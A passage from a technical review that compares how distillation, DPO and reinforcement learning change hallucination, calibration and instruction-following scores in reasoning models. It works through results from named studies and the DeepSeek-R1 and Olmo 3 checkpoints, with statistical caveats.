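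Finally, Yao and colleagues treat lower accuracy as more hallucination. Their grading prompt separates incorrect answers from questions not attempted, but they report only the share of correct answers. Counting wrong answers instead could reverse the conclusion for Qwen3-14B. In Zhao and colleagues' SimpleQA test with thinking on, the model got only 33.1% of the questions wrong, because it declined most of the others. Unless Qwen3-14B-Base also declines most questions, the reasoning model probably gives far fewer wrong answers than its base model, despite its lower accuracy.

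### Repetition, mismatch and confidence

Yao and colleagues also looked for two faults in the wrong answers of one model per route. In flaw repetition, the model keeps repeating the same mistaken reasoning and may reach its length limit before it answers. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer differs from the one reached in the trace. They used Qwen3-32B to judge which answers had each fault.

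| Share of wrong answers, % (SimpleQA / TriviaQA) | Flaw repetition | Think-answer mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (cold start, then RLVR) | 5.6 / 5.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| DeepMath-Zero (RLVR only) | 17.8 / 14.7 | 4.6 / 4.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (distillation) | 9.7 / 17.9 | 1.0 / 1.7 |

These rates limit how much of the drop the faults can explain. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of the TriviaQA questions wrong. Repetition affected 14.7% of those wrong answers, or 9.6% of all questions, and mismatch affected another 2.8% of all questions. Even if all these answers would otherwise have been right, at least 7.6 points of the 20.1-point drop would remain. If only the repetitive answers were repaired, and 54.5% of them were then right (the base model's accuracy), the score would recover by about 5 points.

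The token limit affects how many repetitive responses end without an answer, but Yao and colleagues give only their sampling settings, not the limit. The same calculation isn't possible for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B because they published no accuracy for it. They name the 32B version in their text as the model they examined, but list the 7B version in their table.

Fixing a mismatch between the trace and the final answer doesn't always make the answer right, either. In Yao and colleagues' example, the trace names Freddie Keppard as the founder of the Red Hot Peppers, but the final answer is Fred Hager. They list Keppard as correct, but the founder was Jelly Roll Morton, so both the trace and the answer were wrong.

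Their next measurement was calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and took the share of responses that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. Expected calibration error sorts the $n$ questions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

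A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. Calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. It rose by 0.042 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, by 0.073 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B and by 0.015 to 0.127 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. This matches the pattern in accuracy, but it isn't independent evidence, because a model that becomes less accurate while its answers stay just as consistent will automatically have a higher calibration error. Temperature also affects consistency, and some reasoning models ran at a different temperature from their partners.

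Yao and colleagues then trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations at the end of the question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. From the results, they concluded that the RL-only and distilled models had lost their internal sense of uncertainty. However, the published probe accuracies for all five reasoning models (70.8%, 65.1%, 34.4%, 15.5% and 47.2%) are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies. Four of the five probe accuracies for their partner models also match those models' TriviaQA accuracies.

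A probe that always predicted "correct" would have about the same accuracy as the model, but exact matches on a random fifth of the questions are very unlikely, so a copying error is more plausible. The 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero also makes little sense as a probe result, because always predicting "wrong" would score about 84.5%. Anyone using these figures should first check whether a later version of the paper corrects them.

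Comparing the weights is more useful. Yao and colleagues tested whether bigger changes to the weights cause more forgetting, and their results didn't support the idea. GLM-4-Z1-32B had the largest average change of the four models measured, yet its scores rose on both tests. DeepMath-Zero's average change was almost 300 times smaller, and it lost 20.1 points on TriviaQA. The ratio is only rough, because weights in different model families can have different scales. Still, such a small change suggests that RLVR more likely altered how DeepMath-Zero answers than erased a large store of facts.

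Yao and colleagues acknowledge that "a more comprehensive investigation should be conducted with a more strict variable control", covering the training data, the number of updates and the training settings. Yet they conclude that RL-only training and distillation are the main causes of hallucination in reasoning models, which a comparison of released models cannot establish.

### What makes a pair acceptable

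| Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The partner is the exact checkpoint where the suspected training began | V3 as the partner for R1 |
| The two models have different weights | Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off |
| The developer has documented every stage between them | GPT-4o and o1 |
| Only the suspected stage lies between them | V3-Base and R1, which are four stages apart |
| The tester names the exact release of each model | "V3" or "R1" without a date |
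| Each model gets each prompt, with and without worked examples | R1 tested only with examples |
| The results separate right, wrong, declined and unfinished answers | Accuracy reported as a hallucination rate |
| Both scores are above the guessing level | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on HaluEval-QA |

The requirement about exact releases is easy to overlook because releases with different training can share a family name. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested DeepSeek-V3-0324, which had better reasoning than the original V3, and DeepSeek-R1-0528, which had more reasoning training than the original R1. Yao and colleagues used developers' online services where they could, and these services can switch to a newer release without changing the model's name. Downloading the weights avoids this problem.

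The three RL-only pairs come closest to meeting the list's requirements, because each has a released base model and RLVR is the only training between the two models. They are the best evidence from released models that RLVR can lower a factual score. MiMo's figures need checking first, since Yao and colleagues report 45.4% for its base model in one table and 53.9% in another, and the 53.9% is supposed to be a probe accuracy.

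Even a pair that meets every requirement compares the trained model with one that had no further training. If DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points after RLVR on mathematics problems, the cause could be the reward or the prolonged training on mathematics, which might have done the same damage through SFT. The pair also represents a single training run. When several training stages separate the two models, finding the stage responsible requires the checkpoints between them.

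## Scoring every checkpoint along one training pipeline

When several stages separate two models, scoring the checkpoint saved after each stage shows where the score fell. This takes no new training, but the developer must have kept those checkpoints. The total change in score is the sum of the changes at each stage.

The procedure has four steps.

1. Establish which checkpoint each stage started from. The order of columns in a results table isn't always the order of training.
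2. Run one fixed set of tests on every checkpoint, with the same prompts, decoding settings and scorer, and with a token limit high enough for the longest traces. Record wrong answers, abstentions, unfinished responses and trace length as well as accuracy.
3. Find the stage where the score falls by more than its margin of error.
4. Score the checkpoints saved during that stage.

Scoring the checkpoints within a stage shows whether the fall was sudden or gradual. If the score drops in the first few percent of training steps and then stays flat, the model has probably picked up a new way of answering. A slow decline over the whole stage fits gradual forgetting better. A fall that starts midway may coincide with a change in the recipe, such as new data or a longer response limit.

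Testing every saved checkpoint takes a lot of compute. If the score never rises during the stage, you can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains most of the fall, and so on. This narrows 30 checkpoints to one in about five tests, but it can miss a score that drops and recovers.

Comparing many checkpoints also creates false alarms. With 17 tests and three stages there are 51 changes, and two or three of them would exceed two standard errors by chance. Testers can guard against this by choosing the test of interest beforehand or confirming the drop on a second model. Developers add another bias when they train several versions of a stage and keep the one that scores best. Luck probably raised that version's score a little, so the score can drop at the next stage even if the model got no worse.

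### Instruction-following in the MathIF training runs

Fu and colleagues trained four base models along two routes and scored each result on MathIF. For SFT they used about 18,000 correct reasoning traces from QwQ-32B. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers, either after SFT or directly on the base model. They also tried the direct route with a small extra reward of 0.1 for including the tags that mark a reasoning trace.

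Qwen2.5-7B lost the most. Its hard accuracy (the share of problems on which it obeyed every instruction) was 15.95% before training, 7.86% after SFT, and 7.62% after both SFT and reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning alone, it was 10.48%, or 14.52% with the format reward.

| Problems with every instruction obeyed, out of 420 | Base | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL only | RL only, with format reward |
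|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42 | 33 | 33 | 40 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 33 | 32 | 44 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39 | 33 | 30 | 35 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41 | 34 | 36 | 33 | 33 |

On the two-stage route, Qwen2.5-7B lost 34 problems during SFT and one during the later reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning was strong enough to change the model, since it raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 23.1% to 32.8%. Someone who had only these three checkpoints would blame distillation rather than reinforcement learning for the losses.

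The RL-only run contradicts the conclusion that reinforcement learning wasn't to blame. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model lowered its score by 23 problems, or 2.3 unpaired standard errors. The loss from SFT was larger, at 3.6 standard errors, but the two resulting models differ by only 11 problems (1.3 standard errors). Both kinds of training probably harm this model's instruction-following, but the difference is too small to establish which harms it more.

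The model that had both kinds of training kept 32 problems, rather than the 10 it would have kept if the two losses added up. Reinforcement learning therefore reduces the number of problems kept by 23 when it comes first and by one when it comes second. One explanation is that both kinds of training remove the same behaviour, so whichever comes first causes the loss.

Another explanation is that the score can't fall much below 30 problems, because some instructions, such as a ban on a particular word, are easy to obey by accident. All eight models that went through SFT obeyed every instruction on between 30 and 36 problems, whatever their size. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a released model specialised in mathematics, did so on 32. One could measure this floor by removing the instructions from the prompts and scoring the responses against them anyway. If the result is about 30, Qwen2.5-7B was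 already at the floor after SFT, and its score after the second stage can't show whether reinforcement learning did further harm.

The other three models started close to that level. Their largest fall was nine problems, or about 1.1 unpaired standard errors. Even pooled, they fell from 122 problems out of 1,260 to 100 after SFT, or about 1.5 standard errors. The one clearer result is that Qwen2.5-1.5B's soft accuracy, the average share of instructions obeyed per problem, fell from 27.3% to 20.4% after both stages, at least 2.3 standard errors. Fu and colleagues describe the losses as slight but consistent across the board. The direction is consistent, but each model's falls are all measured from the same base score, so one lucky base score would produce several falls at once.

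The format reward preserved most of Qwen2.5-7B's score, at 61 problems against 44 without it (1.8 standard errors), but had no such benefit for the two Math models. Qwen2.5-7B also gained less in mathematics with the format reward, averaging 24.8% against 28.4% without it. If the scorer removes a tagged trace before checking the instructions, a model that uses the tags reliably would score higher without following instructions any better.

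These runs also say little about the loss that most users would notice, in a chat model that used to follow instructions well. A base model that obeys every instruction on 16% of problems has little of this ability to lose. For chat-tuned models, Fu and colleagues report three pairs on IFEval, in which distillation was the only further training:

| IFEval, % | Before distillation | After |
|---|---|---|
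| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → s1-32B | 81.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct → OlympicCoder-32B | 80.0 | 57.1 |

These losses of 12 to 23 points are too large to be chance, and reinforcement learning on the students can't have caused them. But nobody gave the same three chat models reinforcement learning instead of distillation, so the pairs can't show whether it would have done less damage.

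### The later stages of DeepSeek-R1

R1's cold start lowered its SimpleQA score slightly, and the first round of reinforcement learning then raised it above its original level. *DeepSeek-R1* also gives scores for the two remaining stages, the second rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning.

| Score in % | After the first RL stage (Dev2) | After the second SFT stage (Dev3) | After the second RL stage (R1) |
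|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| IFEval | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

On SimpleQA, SFT again lowered the score, by 3.3 points (3.5 unpaired standard errors), and reinforcement learning again raised it, by 5.2 points (5.4 standard errors). Dev3's 24.9% matches the score of DeepSeek's chat model V3. This may be a coincidence, but the SFT stage that produced Dev3 reused some of V3's factual training questions and could have passed on V3's way of answering them.

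The Chinese version of the test shows the opposite pattern, with a gain from SFT and a loss from reinforcement learning. The second reinforcement learning stage also rewarded harmless responses, which may have made the model decline more questions. DeepSeek gives only the share of correct answers, so the table doesn't show whether this happened. On IFEval, both stages added points.

The second reinforcement learning stage shows why it helps to score checkpoints inside a stage. It lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek added general instructions and rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400. A score at step 1,300 would separate the effect of checkable rewards from that of preference rewards. Without it, we can attribute the 5.2-point gains on SimpleQA and IFEval only to both kinds of reward together.

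It is just as important to compare each checkpoint with the model it was trained from. DeepSeek's cold-start model, Dev1, was trained from V3-Base and scored 2.3 points lower than V3-Base on SimpleQA. DeepSeek's table lists Dev1 immediately after R1-Zero, which is a separate branch, so comparing the adjacent columns would overstate the cold-start loss as 12.5 points (from 30.3% to 17.8%).

DeepSeek's description of the second SFT stage is also ambiguous. Training may have continued from Dev2's weights, or it may have restarted from V3-Base and used Dev2 only to generate traces. If it restarted, Dev3's SimpleQA score should be compared with V3-Base's, and the stage raised the score by 4.8 points instead of lowering it by 3.3.

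### Olmo 3

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is better suited to this procedure than R1 because its developers released the checkpoints and the training data along with the final models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe how they trained its reasoning models, called Think, in three stages after pretraining:

- SFT on about 2.3 million responses, mostly with reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1
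- direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two given responses, on 200,000 pairs
- reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general chat.

They later continued the 32B model's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. They ran the same tests with the same settings on every checkpoint, and removed the reasoning trace before scoring each answer.

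| Score in % | SFT | DPO | RL | Longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| 32B, IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| 32B, PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| 7B, IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | – |
| 7B, IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | – |
| 7B, PopQA | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | – |

Reinforcement learning improved instruction-following at both model sizes, the opposite of its effect on Qwen2.5-7B in the MathIF runs. This is probably because Ettinger and colleagues rewarded instruction-following. Nearly 30% of their prompts contained instructions that a program could check, including kinds taken from IFEval, so IFEval is a poor test here of how well the model follows instructions in general. IFBench is better evidence because it uses instructions that the model hadn't trained on, and scores on IFBench also rose.

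DPO lowered all four instruction-following scores, by 1.7 to 3.3 points. Each of the two IFEval drops is within 1.5 unpaired standard errors, and the developers had chosen the SFT checkpoints partly by their test scores, so some of the fall could be due to SFT scores that were high by chance. But DPO also lowered IFEval, from 79.7% to 75.2%, in a separate experiment on a development version of the 7B model.

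Each pair in that experiment's DPO data has a preferred response from Qwen3 32B and a rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. For comparison, Ettinger and colleagues gave the same development checkpoint more SFT on the preferred responses alone. IFEval fell to 76.0%, almost as far as with DPO. Since both methods lowered the score from the same starting point, the preferred responses they share are a more likely cause than either objective.

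On most other tests, the objective mattered a lot. The extra SFT lowered all ten scores, including MMLU (general knowledge) from 76.1% to 72.6%, while DPO lowered MMLU only to 75.5% and raised the average of the ten. Qwen3 32B was stronger than the student on all ten tests, so imitating a stronger teacher doesn't guarantee an improvement. The developers attribute the decline to Qwen3 32B's responses being weaker than those the student had already learned from.

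#### A fall in factual recall during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the stage that lowered scores on PopQA, a test of short factual questions. The 32B model's score fell by 5.1 points, more than the 3.9 points it had gained from DPO, so it ended below its score after SFT. The standard deviation across repeated runs of PopQA is only about 0.16 points, averaged over 14 models, so random sampling of answers can't explain the fall. The 7B model's score fell by only 1.0 point.

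In the longer run, the 32B model lost 5.1 points in the first 750 steps and 1.0 in the next 1,550, so its average rate of loss fell to about a tenth. IFBench rose by another 20.5 points over those later steps, showing that the model was still changing a lot. This timing is more consistent with an early change in how the model answers than with a steady loss of knowledge. Scoring the checkpoints within the first 750 steps would show how early the drop happened.

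Ettinger and colleagues list the metric for PopQA as "EM Recall", which suggests that a response counts as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. Under that rule, a response that names several candidates has more chances to be marked correct than one that gives only one. If DPO made the final answers longer and reinforcement learning made them shorter, the PopQA score could rise after DPO and fall after reinforcement learning with no change in knowledge. More abstentions would also lower the score. Both explanations are easy to check by sampling answers from the released checkpoints and counting words and abstentions.

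If the fall is real, it isn't clear that a reward for correct answers caused it. The stage also used a language model to grade general chat, and had no KL penalty to protect earlier behaviour. The tables have no PopQA score for the base model under the same conditions, so they can't show whether the first stage, SFT, had already lowered factual recall.

#### Branches and outside tests

The Olmo 3 family also includes chat models, called Instruct. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), they branch off from the Think pipeline after SFT on reasoning traces, then go through their own SFT, DPO and RLVR. For the 7B Instruct model, IFEval rose from 77.9% at the branching point to 81.7% after SFT, 82.0% after DPO and 85.8% after RLVR. DPO lowered the Think model's score by 2.0 points and raised the Instruct model's by 0.3, but the two models had different starting points and preference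 data. Even within this family, it would be too general to say that DPO harms instruction-following.

Outsiders can also use this method on released checkpoints to trace a difference in behaviour, rather than a drop in performance, even if the developers never tested for it. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared how models choose between risky options and scored both Olmo 3 branches after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. It found no systematic change from DPO or reinforcement learning, and suggests that SFT caused most of the difference between the branches.

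*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also gives stage scores, for an earlier model family from the same institute. It reports that RLVR after SFT and DPO improved the chat models' results at both sizes it discusses. A good average like that can hide a loss on one test, as Olmo 3's PopQA scores show, so the individual test scores matter more.

### When a later stage repairs an earlier one

A normal final score doesn't prove that every stage was harmless. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) deliberately damaged a model during SFT, then measured how much of the damage reinforcement learning repaired. They used OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, and the GSM8K word problems.

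They first read wrong solutions from a trial run and sorted the mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operator or leaving out a step. A program then inserted these mistakes into correct worked solutions and carried each wrong number through to the end. They made one clean dataset and 360 damaged ones, which varied in the type and position of the mistake, the share of damaged examples, and whether the working, the final answer or both were wrong. They trained one model on each dataset with SFT, then gave every model the same GRPO training on clean problems.

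| Starting point for GRPO | Accuracy before GRPO, % | Accuracy after GRPO, % |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on clean solutions | 43.6 | 60.7 |
| SFT on fully damaged solutions (average) | 13.8 | about 60 |
| SFT on eight short, wrong sums | – | 69.3 |
| No SFT | – | 35.0 |

A problem counts as solved here if either of two attempts succeeds. Before GRPO, the worst damaged model scored 43.6 points below the clean one. After GRPO, the largest gap was 1.8 points, about one standard error on the 1,319 test problems, so the final scores alone can't identify which models had learned from false arithmetic.

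Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly teaches the form of a solution, while reinforcement learning finds reasoning that works. The eight short sums support this. These three-line examples, such as "655 + 115 = 26", were useless as arithmetic but correctly laid out, and they prepared the model better than thousands of clean solutions did. But SFT on eight examples is also far less training, and the comparison doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the examples' content.

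Part of the benefit of form may come from the scoring. The evaluator accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker, and the model with no SFT wrote poorly formatted responses. With 32 attempts per problem instead of two, that model solved 80.1% of the problems, and no other starting point scored 10 or more points higher. So it could solve most of them but often failed to give a correct, readable answer in one or two tries.

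Some of the damage from SFT was a learned habit rather than lost ability. The models whose scores dropped most had trained on correct working followed by a wrong final answer, so they learned to end sound reasoning with a wrong number. Reinforcement learning should remove that habit easily, since the reward depends on the final number.

Misra and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a model's accuracy before and after GRPO (between −0.06 and 0.00, depending on the number of attempts). The final scores hardly differed, so most of the remaining variation was probably noise, which wouldn't correlate with earlier accuracy. The result still means that a poor score after SFT is a bad reason to discard a checkpoint before reinforcement learning.

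The repair shows that a later training stage can undo an earlier stage's damage when the later stage's reward covers the damaged ability. Here it did, because GRPO trained on the same kind of problem that the test used. The result is limited evidence about factual regressions, because reinforcement learning on mathematics does not directly reward remembering a date. The study also tested neither factual recall nor instruction-following, and it used one small model with short solutions.

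### Why the stage isn't yet the cause

Finding the stage where scores fell narrows the search, but each stage can change several things at once. Olmo 3's developers changed the prompts, the models that wrote the responses and the objective between SFT and DPO, then changed all three again between DPO and reinforcement learning. In the MathIF runs, SFT used only the problems that QwQ-32B solved within 8,192 tokens, less than half of the roughly 40,000 in the dataset. Fu and colleagues also changed how some of the models encode token positions so that they could handle longer text. A fall in scores after that SFT stage could come from imitation, the choice of problems, the longer traces or the altered encoding.

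Trace length is sometimes the easiest of these to rule out. During reinforcement learning of the 7B Olmo 3 Think model, responses first got slightly shorter and then slowly longer, because earlier stages had already taught the model to write very long traces. A drop in score that appears while length is nearly constant must have another cause. When a stage starts from a base model, length usually changes along with everything else, so it is harder to rule out.

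The order of the stages is harder to account for, because each stage's effect depends on the stages before it. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7B Think model from two starting points, one with DPO and one without.

| Score in % | SFT | SFT, then RL | SFT, then DPO | SFT, DPO, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.9 | 82.8 | 75.9 | 82.3 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 42.7 | 48.6 | 50.2 |

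Reinforcement learning raised the IFEval score by 4.9 points when the starting checkpoint had not been through DPO and by 6.4 points when it had. The final scores were nearly equal, so reinforcement learning erased the small loss from DPO. On the science test GPQA, reinforcement learning lowered the score by 3.1 points without DPO and raised it by 1.6 points with DPO. This change of sign is only a hint that the starting checkpoint matters, because each score comes from a single run and GPQA is the noisiest test, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs. Still, a report that reinforcement learning lowered GPQA is incomplete unless it names the starting checkpoint.

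Checkpoint scores only cover training routes that someone has run. For Qwen2.5-7B, the 23-problem loss was not visible in the two-stage route and appeared only in an extra RL-only run. Olmo 3 includes 7B models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, separately for mathematics, coding, instruction-following and a mixture, so outsiders can score that route too. But those models used different prompts from the Think models. To separate the effect of the method from that of the data, someone has to train the same starting checkpoint both ways on the same questions.

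## Training one model by distillation and by reinforcement learning

The experiment trains two copies of one checkpoint on the same questions, one by supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's responses and the other by reinforcement learning. This rules out the starting model and the questions as causes of a gap between the final scores, but the gap could still come from other differences, such as the number of responses each copy was trained on, which model wrote them and how fast the weights changed.

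### One base model and 47,000 mathematics questions

Huan and colleagues ran this experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base with about 47,000 mathematics questions. For SFT, they had a teacher model, Qwen3-32B, answer the questions and kept only responses with a correct final answer. They trained one SFT model on responses written with the teacher's thinking on, which contain long reasoning traces, and another on responses written with thinking off. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers, 16 rollouts per question and no KL penalty.

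| Score in % | Base | SFT, thinking teacher | SFT, non-thinking teacher | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| HEAD-QA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |

On IFEval, both SFT models lost 27 to 28 points, about nine unpaired standard errors. The reinforcement learning model gained 0.8 points, which is easily small enough to be chance. It also scored slightly higher in mathematics than the model trained on thinking traces, so it didn't keep its instruction-following by learning less.

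A second comparison gave a similar result with 232,000 questions on subjects from mathematics to chemistry and business. Huan and colleagues trained the SFT model themselves and compared it with General-Reasoner, which a different group had trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model. The base model scored 69.2% on IFEval, the SFT model 31.7% and General-Reasoner 72.0%, so training only on mathematics probably isn't what made the SFT models worse.

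Their tests of released models include a counterexample that they don't discuss in their conclusions. DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained only with RL, scored 59.8% on IFEval, 24 points below its base model's 83.8%. That loss is almost as large as the losses from SFT. However, the base model's score is suspiciously high, since the chat version of the same model scored only 79.1%.

HEAD-QA provides this experiment's best evidence about factual knowledge, since HaluEval's scores were below the guessing level and none of the other tests requires recalling obscure facts. Both SFT models lost just under 3 points on HEAD-QA, while the reinforcement learning model gained 2.6. On a test of roughly 2,700 questions, each change is about two unpaired standard errors. Hou and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-7B, which lost about 2 points after SFT on a teacher's solutions and none after reinforcement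 learning. Together, these results suggest that imitating a teacher's mathematics solutions slightly reduces a model's medical knowledge. SFT doesn't always cause this loss, since SFT on the 232,000 mixed questions raised the HEAD-QA score to 39.9%.

#### A summary index that can mislead

Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a Transferability Index. For each group of tests, they average the relative gains over the base model, then divide by the same average for mathematics:

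$$\mathrm{TI}_{\mathrm{non}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\mathrm{non}}}{\Delta R_{\mathrm{math}}}$$

The subscript "non" stands for four tests that they class as not needing reasoning: CoQA, MC-TACO, IFEval and HaluEval. The index was +29 after reinforcement learning, −41 after SFT on thinking traces and −250 after SFT on non-thinking responses.

The model trained on non-thinking responses lost 45% on average across the four tests, less than the 65% lost by the model trained on thinking traces. Its index of −250 is still six times as large because its average gain in mathematics was only 18%, compared with 157%, and dividing by a small gain makes the index large. The +29 is also unreliable, because nearly nine-tenths of it comes from CoQA, a test of short answers to questions about a passage. The developer's finished Qwen3-14B scored 44.1% on CoQA with thinking off and 2.6% with thinking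 on, so the CoQA score probably depends heavily on how briefly a model answers. The separate test scores are a safer guide than the index.

### Long and short teacher responses

The two SFT models learned from responses of different lengths, so comparing them tests the effect of trace length. IFEval scores fell by 26.9 points after training on thinking traces and by 27.8 points after training on the much shorter non-thinking responses. The fall therefore doesn't require long traces.

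It may still explain some of the fall in the thinking model, because equal losses can have different causes. The finished Qwen3-14B scored 90.5% on IFEval with thinking off and 42.9% with thinking on. Writing a trace, or having the scorer count it as part of the response, is apparently enough to produce a score close to the thinking model's 42.3%. Four released 7B models trained on reasoning traces also scored between 40% and 48%, although three started from a chat model that scored 80.0% and the fourth from a base model that scored 32.2%. Removing the traces and rescoring would show how much instruction-following the thinking model had lost. The length of the non-thinking model's IFEval responses would also help, but Huan and colleagues don't report it.

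On MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, trace length looks like a better explanation. The score fell by 29.5 points after SFT on thinking traces and by only 1.6 after SFT on non-thinking responses.

However, MC-TACO may not have measured common sense in these models. Each question requires a yes or no judgment of whether a proposed answer is plausible. Two of the released models scored exactly 33.9%, while the finished Qwen3-14B with thinking on and the non-thinking SFT model both scored exactly 66.1%. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if some models always answered "yes" and others always answered "no". The base model's 67.7% is barely above the higher score, and the thinking model's 38.2% is close to the lower one. If Huan and colleagues used the testing package's standard version of MC-TACO, the package compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and the models wrote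 no trace. SFT on long traces may then have changed which word the model gives the higher probability, but trace length during the test can't have caused the low scores.

### How far each model moved from the base model

To explain the results, Huan and colleagues measured drift, or how different each trained model had become from the base model. One of their measures is the KL divergence between the models' output probabilities. For two distributions $q$ and $p$ over possible outputs $y$, it is

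$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as $q$ favours outputs that are unlikely under $p$. On IFEval prompts, the divergence from the base model was 0.283 for the non-thinking SFT model and 0.019 for the reinforcement learning model. On MATH-500, it was 0.372 for the SFT model and 0.084 for the reinforcement learning model. Reinforcement learning thus changed the model less on both tests, and the relative difference was larger on IFEval, whose prompts were unrelated to its training.

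They also looked at tokens that each model chose but the base model ranked lower. The average change in rank was 10.6 places for the non-thinking SFT model and 0.98 for the reinforcement learning model. Their counts of changed tokens are less convincing. For the resignation email mentioned earlier, they report 158 changed tokens after SFT and 14 after reinforcement learning, but the repetitive SFT response was at least ten times as long, so the share of changed tokens was probably about the same.

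The remaining measure uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data varies most. Huan and colleagues applied it to the models' internal activations, kept the top two directions at each layer, and measured how far the average position had moved. On the non-reasoning tests, the shift was 36.9 after reinforcement learning, 38.2 after SFT on thinking traces and 113.7 after SFT on non-thinking responses. Although the first two shifts are almost equal, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 70.0% on IFEval and the model trained on thinking traces scored 42.3%.

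Measuring the PCA shift can't replace testing what a model has lost. Two released models, S1.1-32B and LIMO-32B, were both trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by SFT, and both had a PCA shift of 7.5. However, the IFEval score fell from 79.1% to 52.8% for S1.1-32B and only to 75.9% for LIMO-32B.

None of these measures explains why the SFT model moved further. Huan and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times as high for SFT as for reinforcement learning ($5\times10^{-5}$ against $10^{-6}$). The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, so the higher rate could account for some of the extra drift. They didn't test this by training an SFT model at a lower rate.

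### Unequal amounts of data

The two arms also trained on different numbers of responses. Huan and colleagues ran both for about one and a half passes through the questions, which gave SFT at most about 70,000 responses. Reinforcement learning ran for 140 steps with 512 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, which comes to more than 1.1 million responses.

Hou and colleagues argue that this kind of inequality has made SFT look worse than it is. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 17,391 math questions, with eight rollouts per question. They then built SFT datasets that matched the reinforcement learning run in four ways.

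| What SFT matches | Responses in the SFT data | Average on general reasoning, compared with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with one correct response each | about 15,000 | Clearly lower |
| Questions solved at least once during reinforcement learning, with one correct response each | about 10,000 | Lower, but better than matching all questions |
| Correct rollouts for each question | about 39,600 | Slightly lower |
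| All rollouts for each question, including wrong ones | about 138,000 | Equal, with responses from the RLVR-trained model |

Matching only the solved questions improved the result, even though it removed a third of the data. Hou and colleagues suggest that SFT may do harm when it makes the model copy solutions to questions that are too hard for it.

Most of these rollouts contained sound reasoning, although SFT also teaches the model to reproduce their wrong answers. Qwen3-32B judged the intermediate steps to be right or mostly right in 91% of a sample, and Qwen2.5-32B did so in 82%. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 wrong rollouts with new correct ones, the average hardly changed (43.4% against 43.7%). This might not carry over to factual questions. A wrong answer about someone's birthday has no useful working in it, so SFT would teach only the false date.

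Training on more data takes more computation, so Hou and colleagues trained on the 39,600 correct responses for three passes, which takes roughly as much computation as one pass through all 138,000. General reasoning was worse than with the full set, so extra passes over the same responses didn't make up for having fewer different ones.

Their explanation is that more responses cover more ways of solving a problem. A language model sorted the solution methods into 138 kinds. With one response per question, 101 of these appeared at least 100 times each, and with eight responses, 132 did. Models that had seen more of the rare methods also used them more often on other subjects. In a further experiment, removing rare methods from the training data made the model use them less. But Hou and colleagues report only how often the model used those methods and how often they led to a right answer,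 not an overall score, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap the rare methods explain.

#### Who wrote the responses

Matching the number of responses was not enough when the responses came from the stronger teacher, Qwen3-14B.

| Average over 12 general reasoning tests, % | One correct response per question | All rollouts matched |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's responses | 34.9 | 36.7 |
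| SFT on the RLVR-trained model's responses | 38.7 | 43.7 |
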